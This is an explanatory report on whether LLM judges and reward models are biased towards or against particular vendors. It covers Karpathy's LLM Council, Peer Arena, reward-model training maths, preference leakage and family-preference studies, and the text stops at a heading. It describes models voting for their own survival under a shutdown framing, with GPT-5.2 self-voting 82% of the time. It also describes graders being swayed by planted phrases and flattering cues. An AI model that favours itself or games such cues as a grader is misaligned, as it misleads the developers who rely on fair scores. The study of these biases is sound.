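# Narrative bias in language model feedback: do models disfavour one vendor's outputs?

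## The question, and a panel of models that ranked one vendor last

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. Training a model requires scoring far more responses than people could read, so developers have a second model score them. Many published rankings of models use the same method, as do companies' checks on their own chatbots. The graders are often made by the vendors whose products they grade, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

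Vendor bias is a systematic difference between the scores a grader gives to equally good outputs from different vendors. It is hard to establish because a grader that always ranks one vendor last may be ranking the outputs correctly.

### The LLM Council

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released a small program called LLM Council. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing...* reports that he wrote it over a weekend because he wanted to read a book with several models. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description of the program's three stages. First, the program sends the user's question to several models, and each writes an answer. It then asks the models to review and rank one another's work. Last, a "chairman" model writes the reply the user sees.

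According to VentureBeat, the default council consisted of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The program removed the names from the answers before asking for a ranking by accuracy and insight. This made it a blind comparison, in which the judge is not told who produced each response. Gemini also served as chairman, and in that role it received the question, the answers and the rankings together.

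Karpathy wrote on X that when he tried the council on book chapters, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and rated Claude lowest. He was surprised that they were often willing to rank another model's answer above their own, which implies that each model's own answer was among those it ranked. Karpathy himself found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's answers, which he called "condensed and processed".

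VentureBeat reports that Karpathy disagreed with the panel about which model deserved first place. The article does not record whether he thought Claude deserved last place, so the only human judgment in the story does not contradict the panel's ranking of Claude. The observation also came without a count of chapters or questions, or a table of ranks. It was one man's impression of a program he had told people he would not support. That impression is a good reason to look for vendor bias, but it is close to worthless as a measurement, and Karpathy did not offer it as one.

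### Peer Arena, where a Claude model came first

A Claude model came first in Peer Arena, an experiment with different rules by a developer called Oddbit. In each game, five models hold a conversation in which each speaks five times. Each then votes in private for the one model that should "survive", having read in the prompt that the others will be shut down. A model may vote for itself. The hosts of the podcast Limitless said the experiment included 17 models and 298 games.

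Names were visible in at least some rounds. The prompt in Oddbit's *Game 8df236fb* lists every participant by vendor and model, so GPT-5.1 had the labels of Claude 3 Opus and Grok 4 in its context throughout. Oddbit's *Game 2a94ddb5* has the same kind of list, and three of its five participants were Anthropic models. The hosts in Limitless' *Testing AI Morality in Competitive Social Games* say that other rounds hid the names.

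Mordi's *Claude 4.5 Ranks #1 in Peer Arena While GPT-5.2 Records 82% Self-Vote* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 finished first with a rating of 1699. The site's own pages, Oddbit's *gpt-5.1* and *gpt-5.2*, put the two OpenAI models second and third, consistent with that result. Oddbit's *claude-haiku-4.5* puts a smaller Anthropic model seventh.

| Model | Peer rating | Votes for itself | Games won |
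|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1699 | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1691 | 66% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1687 | 82% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1439 | 25% | 14% |

The order at the top means little. If these ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, an eight-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of games, and GPT-5.1 had played only 70. Speaking order mattered far more. GPT-5.1 won 53% of the time when it spoke first and 80% when it spoke last.

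The voting columns are more useful. GPT-5.2 voted for itself in four games out of five, and it drops from third place to eighth on a second rating that, according to the podcast's hosts, excludes self-votes. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely voted for itself. It gave GPT-5.1 23% of its votes, about twice the share it gave itself, and was GPT-5.1's largest outside supporter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the largest outside supporter of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.1 voted for another model, it chose GPT-5.2 eight times and Claude Opus 4.5 six times. These tallies cannot measure partiality without a count of how often each pair met, but they do not look like models siding with other models from their own vendor.

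Oddbit marks both OpenAI models "+1 in anonymous" and Claude Haiku 4.5 "+3 in anonymous". If those figures are places gained when the names were hidden, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 moved up to first and second, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell to third or lower. Opus would then have ranked higher with its name shown and Haiku lower, whereas a general prejudice for or against Anthropic would have moved both in the same direction.

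Claude came last in the council, where names were hidden, and first in Peer Arena, where they were shown, but too much else differed between the two contests to attribute the change to the names. The council ranked explanations of a text, while Peer Arena's voters chose which participant in a debate should continue to exist, after each had argued its case. The two contests also included different Claude models.

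### Reward models and judges

Both panels consisted of judges, which are general language models told in writing to say which of two answers to a question is better. The written instruction may instead ask for a mark out of ten or a ranking of several answers. The judge replies in text, often with its reasons, and whoever runs it can change the criteria by rewriting the instruction. Judges score benchmarks that have no answer key and review the output of products already in use.

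A reward model has the narrower job of taking a prompt and a response and returning a single number. Its developer trains it on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label showing which one a person or another model preferred, until it tends to give the preferred response the higher number. The developer then uses it to train a second model. The second model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model is not asked to rewrite anything and usually gives no reasons that could be inspected, so evidence about judges, such as Karpathy's, does not carry over to reward models without further work.

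A skew in either kind of grader affects more than individual scores. Suppose a reward model slightly lowers the score of every response written in one vendor's style. Nobody would notice this in a single score, but over a training run the algorithm compares a great many responses and pushes the trained model away from that style, including whatever was good about it. If a developer uses the same reward model to choose among responses from several vendors' models, the training data will fill with the favoured ones.

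Leaderboards also affect model development. On Arena, a public site, people compare two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one before seeing the names. The operator, then called LMArena, told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. When a leaderboard uses language models as judges instead of people, those judges gain that influence.

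Drawing on Karpathy's experience, VentureBeat warned that a company whose automated judge rewards sprawling answers will see its quality scores rise while customers who wanted short answers leave. A judge that marks down one vendor's outputs could likewise lead the company to buy the wrong model.

### Four explanations for a last place

Claude's position in the council could have come about in four ways, and more than one of them may have been at work.

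The simplest explanation is that the vendor's answers were worse. To test this, someone would have to compare the council's ranking with a measure of quality that does not come from the judges themselves, such as verified answers or ratings by experts who do not know which model wrote each answer. Book chapters have no answer key, and Karpathy did not collect such ratings.

Averages can also hide the reason for a low score. MemClaw runs blind panels and publishes the results on its own site. In its *PeerRank · Run “Mondial”* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came third with an average of 8.38, behind GPT-5.6 at 8.52 and Kimi K3 at 8.39. Four of Claude's eighty answers were blank, which MemClaw takes to be safety refusals, and three judges gave each blank about one point out of ten. MemClaw estimates that without those twelve scores the average would have been roughly 8.77, enough for first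 place. The estimate is generous, since a blank answer serves the user poorly, but it traces the lower ranking to four blank answers, and prejudice isn't needed to explain why judges marked those down.

Style is another possible explanation. When two answers are equally sound but differ in length, layout or tone, a judge may reward the longer or more confident one. Karpathy's complaint fits this explanation fairly well, since the panel's favourite was the model he found too wordy. VentureBeat suggested that models may share a bias towards verbosity, certain formatting or rhetorical confidence. This remains a conjecture, because the evidence comes from one reader and one kind of text.

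A related possibility is task mismatch, where a model scores low because of how it handles one kind of task. Someone who wants a full discussion of a chapter is right to mark down a thin answer, but might welcome the same brevity in an email summary. In that case the judges' scores would be sound, and the vendor would not rank last on other tasks. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by rewriting the answers to a common length and format, or by keeping the models and changing the task.

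The third explanation is self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants, or family preference, where it does the same for other models from its vendor or lineage. At first sight, neither can explain the council's result, because each vendor had one seat, so every answer had one judge from its own vendor and three from other vendors.

The symmetry breaks if some models favour themselves more than others do. Suppose four models write equally good answers and each ranks all four. Three always put their own answer first and order the rest at random, while the fourth orders all four at random. The three that favour themselves then get an average rank of about 2.4, and the impartial one comes last with about 2.9. Peer Arena's self-votes, 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 82% for GPT-5.2, suggest that such differences can be large, at least when survival is at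 stake. However, Karpathy remarked that council members often preferred an answer other than their own, though he did not say which members.

Some operators have rules to stop judges favouring their own models. On a small leaderboard by markstent, four judges from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba score the field, and no judge may score its own family. MemClaw leaves self-ratings out of its averages. In MemClaw's *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), a blind run with five models and 100 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first at 8.87, so blind panels of models do not always rank Anthropic last. These rules remove a judge's bias towards itself, but not any bias against a vendor that the remaining judges share. The high agreement among judges that markstent reports does not rule out a shared bias, because judges with the same bias would also agree.

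The remaining possible cause is reputation. Language models learn from text that includes reviews of earlier models, complaints about them and the vendors' own publicity, so a vendor's reputation could in principle affect a judge's score for an answer regardless of the answer's quality. This report uses "narrative bias" to mean vendor bias that comes from what a judge has learned about a vendor's reputation, not from the text it is judging. The term is not established in this sense. Vendor bias is broader and includes, for example, a judge giving one vendor's outputs lower scores because of their long paragraphs, even if it has learned nothing about the company.

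The most direct sign of narrative bias would be a label effect, a change in score when the stated author changes but the text does not. Karpathy's council cannot show one, because its judges saw no names. Reputation could have affected its rankings only if a judge recognised the author from its style and marked the answer down for that reason, and Karpathy did not test whether either happened. Peer Arena showed names in some games and hid them in others, but the models wrote a new conversation each time, so the text changed along with the names and the effect of the names alone cannot be isolated.

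## How a reward model could learn to prefer a vendor

A reward model normally doesn't receive the author's name, just as Karpathy's judges didn't, so any preference for a vendor must depend on the text itself. Ordinary training can produce such a preference even when nobody involved cares which company wrote which text.

### The training objective

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people would prefer one response to the other:

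P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the gap x between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Chess ratings use the same curve in different units.

Given preference pairs, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

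loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models this way at the Allen Institute for AI for *RewardBench 2*, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) still gives the same formula and loss.

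The loss depends only on the gap between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to both rewards would not change the loss, so a raw reward of 7 means little on its own. Because the loss has no term for why a response was chosen, the reward model can reduce it by using any feature of the text that helps predict the choice, whether or not that feature relates to quality.

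### The source as a shortcut

One such feature is a style fingerprint, the regularities of wording, length and formatting that reveal which model wrote a text. Even a small model can detect these fingerprints, and they can carry over to other models trained on the text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained separate "student" models on the outputs of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. They then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to identify which of the three students had written a text. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

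Now suppose that a training set contains many pairs with one response from vendor A and one from vendor B, and that A's response wins 70% of them. A may have earned those wins, perhaps by getting its facts right more often. But the reward model cannot check facts. It can detect A's fingerprint, and it can add some number of points, w, whenever the fingerprint is present. With nothing else to go on, its average loss on these pairs is

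−0.7 log sigmoid(w) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−w)

The loss is smallest when sigmoid(w) = 0.7, which gives w = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61, and the model now picks the right winner in 70% of the pairs, so it has improved on the checks a developer would normally run.

When two responses in a new pair are equally good, A's response still gets the 0.85 points, so the model gives it a 70% chance of winning. A response from B that should win 70% of the time on its merits gets only a 50% chance.

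The effect can be even larger in use. If two responses would otherwise score the same, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring one will choose the response with the extra 0.85 points every time, rather than only as often as the probabilities imply.

This shortcut produces vendor bias but not narrative bias, because the reward model would have learned the same weight even if nobody had ever written about A.

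The weight a reward model puts on the fingerprint depends on what else it can detect. If it could check the facts, and A won only because of factual accuracy, the fingerprint would add no information and its best weight would be zero. A real reward model can probably detect some of what makes an answer good, and uses the fingerprint as a proxy for the rest.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) divide the causes of a preference into real quality, which depends on the prompt, and "artifacts" of the responses, which do not. In the extreme case, where the two are perfectly correlated in the training data, weight can move from one to the other without changing any prediction, and it is impossible to tell from the data which the labellers cared about. Their everyday example of an artifact is length. If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs, a model can be right 80%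 of the time by counting words.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the front of 10% of the chosen responses. They trained a reward model on this data and had it pick the best of 8 or of 64 new responses, some of which began with the same words. It picked responses with the planted opening more often than a model trained with the remedy described below. This is the nearest published analogue to rewarding a vendor's fingerprint, but not a very close one. The planted phrase was rare and almost perfectly predictive of the chosen response, whereas a vendor's fingerprint would be common and predict it perhaps 70% of the time. Their reward model also took both responses as input together instead of scoring each alone.

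Such cues still affect reward models. In one test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the experimenters appended a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one. One reward model had correctly preferred 2 August 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but it preferred 4 July once the sentences were added. Length and formatting are the best-known cues of this kind, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' preference for them to the models' training data.

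### What would break the shortcut

The simplest protection is to compare responses from the same source. If A's model wrote both, the fingerprint adds w to each score and the subtraction cancels it, so a reward model trained only on such pairs can't improve its predictions by recognising A. In a mixed training set, these pairs don't directly lower w, but they train the model to use other differences between good and bad responses, which leaves less for the fingerprint to explain.

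Malik and colleagues use the same method to test reward models. In the part of their benchmark that checks whether a response follows a precise instruction, they take all responses to a given prompt from one model to keep general quality roughly constant.

The developer could also balance the wins so that A and B each win half of their pairs. For a model that sees only the fingerprint, the best weight is then ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Discarding some of A's wins until the score is even works for a reward model that can't judge quality at all, but it overcorrects for one that judges quality well. A's responses are still better on average in the remaining data, yet they win only half the time. The model can fit this by putting a weight of ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, on A's fingerprint, which would bias it against A. Matching the responses for quality before anyone compares them would be safer,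 but that requires a separate measure of quality.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using responses to other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and they label two responses to other prompts as a tie. If one off-topic response came from vendor A and the other from vendor B, the tie would pull the fingerprint's weight towards zero without anyone having to decide whose work is better. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues tried it on length and on their planted phrase, but not on vendors.

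The choice of labellers matters too. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when a reward model could separate good reasons from spurious ones without being told which are which. Under their assumptions, including that each labeller's verdict is a weighted sum of hidden features, it can do so if every labeller responds to all the good reasons and no spurious reason is common to them all. The model cannot distinguish a spurious reason that every labeller shares from a good one. A data set with a single labeller fails this condition because there are no other labellers who lack that labeller's spurious reasons.

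### A measured lean towards the model's own lineage

The argument so far shows that a reward model could come to prefer a source. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models do, and knew of no earlier analysis of this question. Other researchers had already looked for such preferences in prompted judges, where recent findings are mixed, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

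The researchers collected a response to each of 977 prompts from eight models. Their reward models fell into three groups, which started from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's Tulu. Every reward model scored all eight responses to every prompt.

The raw scores could not be compared across reward models, because training fixes only the gaps between scores. One reward model may give scores between −5 and 5 and another between 10 and 40, with no way to tell from the scores how the two scales correspond. Malik and colleagues therefore converted each reward model's scores for each prompt into ranks, then averaged the ranks it gave each of the eight writers.

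They then compared reward models with one another, so they did not have to determine whose responses were better. In an invented example, the Llama and Tulu groups rank Qwen's responses 5.0 out of eight on average, and the Qwen group ranks them 4.6. The lean is the 0.4-place difference, which response quality cannot explain because all three groups ranked the same responses.

Each group did rank its own lineage's responses higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant, though they chart its size without giving a number. Another of their results suggests that the preference has little effect on accuracy scores. When they built the factual part of their benchmark, they tried taking all four responses to a question from one model and also taking them from several. Reward models' scores under the different methods correlated at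 above 0.85. A large preference for particular sources would have changed the reward models' order more than that.

The preference data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than did those trained on a collection called Skywork. Malik and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the Tulu data include responses written by an early version of Tulu. The lean towards the starting model remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same data. A reward model's preference for a source can therefore come from both the model it started as and the pairs it was trained on.

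The design detects only differences between groups of reward models, so it cannot reveal a bias against Anthropic that all three groups share. Panels that leave out self-ratings have the same limitation. The results do support a mild form of family preference.

Developers may put up with this lean because a reward model from the same lineage as the model in training may give better results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. A reward model built from Tulu raised Tulu's average across nine tests from 54.1 to 60.4. One built from Llama had scored higher on the reward-model benchmark but raised the average only to 54.5. They ran the experiment only on Tulu, and the lean may not have caused the gap. Still, a developer who read these results would choose a reward model from the same lineage, and would get the lean along with it.

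### What the starting model passes on

A reward model starts as a language model, usually one already trained to follow instructions. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then trains the model on preference pairs. When this training begins, the model's parameters still contain whatever it learned earlier.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked at how much of this survives. They had ten widely used open-weight reward models score every word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama had scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference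 data.

The difference held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the models were responding to the meaning of the words. The effect was medium by convention (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

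Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words, before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on more data reduced it further, and with about 100,000 preference pairs the difference between Llama and Gemma had largely gone. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though the team's training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

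Inheritance of this kind may be one reason for the lean that Malik and colleagues measured, since a reward model may give higher scores to text that resembles its ancestor's output. But pretraining cannot explain all of the variation between reward models. Tulu and the instruction-following Llama descend from the same pretrained Llama model, yet the reward models built on them differed in how highly they ranked Tulu's responses, so some of that difference must have come from later training.

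This is also the most plausible way for narrative bias to enter a reward model. If a preference for the word "freedom" can survive preference training, perhaps an attitude to a company can too. But, as with the council's judges, that attitude could affect a score only if the reward model recognised the company from unsigned prose. Christian and colleagues tested single words, not vendors' names or outputs, so their results make inherited attitudes believable in general but provide no evidence of an attitude to a vendor.

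### Who labelled the pairs

Much of the evidence above concerns reward models trained at least partly on GPT-4o's judgments, although people often describe reward models as stand-ins for human judgment. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu preference data, which consist of about 270,000 pairs. The Skywork collection adds another 80,000 from existing data sets, and Malik and colleagues do not say who labelled those. If these reward models prefer certain sources, they may therefore have learned that preference from GPT-4o. Ng and colleagues' argument implies that data labelled by GPT-4o alone could not be used to distinguish its quirks from good reasons.

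A reward model can learn different preferences from human labels than from a language model's labels. *Under the Surface* (2024) trained small reward models on one or the other, using two data sets. Those trained on human labels predicted 49% and 80% of held-out human preferences, but only 33% and 67% of a language model's. Those trained on a language model's labels predicted 66% and 75% of its preferences, but only 34% and 69% of people's. The reward models were old and very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a lean found with GPT-4o's labels would be the same with human labels. It could be smaller or favour a different source.

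A clean test would repeat Malik and colleagues' comparison on reward models trained only on human labels. None of the studies discussed here did this. Outsiders also cannot run the comparison where it would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the reward models that shape their main products.

### Preference leakage

A language model can give inflated grades to a model trained on data from a related language model. Li and colleagues named this "preference leakage". Their experiments used prompted judges, not reward models, but they measured how a preference for one model's text spreads through training data, and reward models learn from similar data.

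Researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each model's responses. The student was Mistral 7B in one round and Qwen 2.5 14B in another. Both were versions without earlier instruction training, which might have affected the result. The three original models then judged the students' answers against one another on two standard sets of questions.

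The leakage score compares two judges at a time. Each student has one win rate from the judge whose responses trained it and another from the other judge. The student's score is the percentage by which the first win rate exceeds the average of the two, and the final score is the mean for the two students. For example, if each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that same student 38%, the average would be 50%. The score would be 24%, because the 12-percentage-point gap between 62% and 50% is 24% of the average.

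That is about what happened with GPT-4o and Gemini, whose average score was 23.6% with Mistral as the student and 27.9% with Qwen. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, while GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Every large score involves Gemini, so the results may reflect a difference between Gemini and the other two judges rather than a general tendency for judges to favour their own students. The score also shows only that two judges disagree, not which of them is closer to the truth.

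Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral as the student.

| What trained the student | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Responses written by the judge | 23.6% |
| Responses written by an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Responses written by an earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
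| Responses written by a close relative of the judge from the same vendor | 8.9% |
| Responses written by a more distant relative from the same vendor | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of other models' responses | 5.2% |
| No training, only examples of the judge's responses in the prompt | −2.7% |

The 5.2% figure is the closest to the case of a reward model, because the judge wrote none of the text and only marked which of two responses it preferred, as GPT-4o did for the Tulu data. The judge's preferences still influenced the student, but far less than when the student copied the judge's prose.

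The judges evidently favoured their own students' writing because of features of the text, and did not seem to recognise whose it was. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick it out, the judges did about as well as guessing. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, so a good part of that preference came from something else. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

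Sharing a vendor had little effect. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. It was 2.8% when the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, though these older models may also have been poorer judges. The preference appears to depend more on how closely particular models resemble each other than on which company made them.

Leakage may therefore benefit models from companies other than the judge's developer. Many developers train on text from other companies' models. If GPT-4o is the judge, developers that trained on its responses could gain an advantage over a vendor that wrote or commissioned all its own data. That vendor would then rank lower even if its answers were just as good and the judge had no bias against the company itself.

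## Blind panels in which every model judges every other

Separating a judge's leanings from the quality of the responses requires every judge to score every vendor's responses. Karpathy's council was set up this way, but he published no scores. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger panel and shows that the most natural reading of its results is misleading.

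The study used four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family answered 194 prompts from three standard sets of open-ended questions, giving six pairs of responses per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. Awuni and colleagues state that the human raters in a side study did not know which model had written each response. They don't explicitly state this for the judges, but they don't describe giving the judges any model names.

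A response that beat its rival in both orders earned 1 point of support from the judge, one that lost in both earned 0, and one that won only once earned 0.5. P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gave candidate family c across prompts and rivals. A value of 0.5 means the judge preferred c about as often as it preferred c's rivals.

### Rows and columns

The obvious test for bias is whether a judge supported its own family more than the other three. Qwen's judge supported Qwen at 0.620 and the other families at an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. Yi's judge supported Yi at 0.497 and the others at an average of 0.501. By this test, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks impartial.

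But the other judges also rated Qwen highest and Yi lowest. To see how this affects the test, Awuni and colleagues split each judge's support into parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is how generous judge j is to everyone, b_c is how well candidate c does across all the judges, and γ_jc is any extra support judge j gives to c. Because one response's gain in a pair is the other's loss, no judge can be generous to everyone, so μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero. The γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

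Subtracting along a judge's row, as in the test above, gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff) for family f, where γ_ff is the bias and b_f is the candidate's general strength, which doesn't depend on the judge. The strength term dominated in this panel. The row scores correlated at 0.95 with the families' abilities, which Awuni and colleagues estimated from the panel's verdicts with the Bradley–Terry formula.

The remedy, which Malik and colleagues used with reward models, is to keep the candidate fixed and change the judge. Subtracting the other three judges' average support for Qwen from the Qwen judge's support for Qwen cancels the strength term and leaves (4/3)γ_ff. Awuni and colleagues call this difference a lift.

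| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

All four lifts are positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Their average is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Yi's judge favours its own family as much as Qwen's does. It looked impartial in the row comparison because Yi's responses generally did badly.

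The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues reran the analysis in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, and got averages from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Dropping Qwen's judge cut the main figure to 3.7 points.

They also say that no judge scored its own text, which would make this family preference rather than self-preference. But they had both a large and a small model from each family judge the same responses, and they don't say which size of model wrote them. If one of these judges wrote the responses from its family, its run also measured some self-preference.

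A lift of this size can change results. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a language model as judge, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. The lift and this gap are different measures, but comparing them gives a sense of scale.

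### Checking the lift against human ratings

The column comparison assumes that all the judges detect the same merits in a response. Yi's judge might detect real merits in Yi's responses that the others miss, in which case the lift would not be a bias.

Three researchers with graduate training in language processing therefore labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models they came from. Awuni and colleagues dropped one researcher, who had left no notes and whose labels barely agreed with the others'. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched with verdicts from all four judges.

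On those pairs, sharing a family with the judge raised a response's odds of support by about 45%, and by about 47% once the analysis controlled for the human verdict. If the judges had been rewarding quality that people also see, controlling for that verdict should have lowered the figure.

The check is fairly weak because two careful readers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. Differences too subtle for them to label consistently could still explain part of the lift.

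### Order effects

In 55.4% of the pairs, the judge changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8% of pairs, the Yi judge in 53.4%, the Llama judge in 47.3% and the Qwen judge in 42.1%.

Ordinary indecision cannot explain the highest rates of self-contradiction. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p, independently each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability q contradicts itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can approach 100%. Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88. The panel as a whole chose the response shown first 77.8% of the time.

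This is position bias, which is unrelated to the vendor unless the order of presentation depends on the vendor. A panel that always listed one vendor's answer last could rank that vendor last for this reason alone.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias, because a verdict that reverses with the order counts as half a point for each side. This scoring also discards any family preference the judge had in those pairs, so the average preference of 6.7 points is probably too low. The average was 21.1 points among pairs where the verdict stayed the same in both orders, but Awuni and colleagues don't offer this as a corrected figure because Qwen's judge supplied far more of those verdicts than Gemma's did.

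### Familiar text

Familiarity may explain why a judge prefers its own family's writing even when it doesn't know whose it is. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text, so its probabilities for a finished response show how predictable the response is to that model. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of every response. Judges gave each piece of their own family's text a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for text from other families.

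Adding predictability to a statistical model of the verdicts that already controlled for estimated quality and length reduced the coefficient for sharing a family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The odds advantage of a same-family response dropped from about 35% to about 12% but remained statistically significant.

This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because coefficients in models of this kind can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable is not a cause. Something else, such as similar training data, could also make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would change how predictable a response is while keeping its quality fixed, which they did not do.

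Still, familiarity could explain why Li and colleagues' judges favoured their students' writing without being able to recognise it, since a judge can find a text easy to predict without knowing who wrote it. To the extent that familiarity causes the vendor bias, it is not narrative bias.

### A dislike that every judge shares

Like Malik and colleagues' comparison of reward models, the column comparison cannot detect a dislike that every judge shares.

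Yi's responses received 0.497 from Yi's judge and 0.421 from the others, a lift of 0.076. Suppose every judge, including Yi's, gave Yi 0.05 less for reasons unrelated to quality. The figures would become 0.447 and 0.371, and the lift would still be 0.076. The other three families would split the lost 0.05, each gaining about 0.017 from every judge, so their lifts would not change either.

In the equation, a penalty that every judge applies to a candidate becomes part of b_c, the term for the candidate's strength. Yi's b_c is about −0.06, which could mean that its responses were that much worse than average, or that they were only 0.01 worse and every judge took off another 0.05 out of dislike. Both explanations predict the same 9,312 judgments. Awuni and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their equation.

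They also piloted a fifth model, Falcon 40B, but left it out of the main results. Its average support as a candidate was 0.063, while the other families scored between 0.56 and 0.65. As a judge, it declared a tie 88.5% of the time. Falcon was very probably a poor model for this task, and leaving it out was reasonable. But its low support came from the panel's own verdicts, and it would also have been low if the judges shared a dislike of Falcon's style. The human ratings can't rule this out, because they covered only pairs from the other four families.

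A dislike that a vendor's own judge does not share is easier to detect, but it can be mistaken for favouritism by that judge. Yi's lift of 0.076 could mean that Yi's judge was too generous to Yi or that the other three were too harsh on it, since the subtraction gives the same number either way. Calling the lift "same-family preference" assumes the first explanation.

Only an outside standard, such as Awuni and colleagues' human labels, can resolve these ambiguities. Comparing the judges' rankings with those labels could show whether the judges ranked any family lower than people did, but Awuni and colleagues don't report that comparison. If the 248 pairs were spread evenly across families, each family would appear in about 124. Chance would then move its win rate by four or five percentage points, so a shared penalty of 0.05 would be hard to detect.

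### Using human scores as the standard

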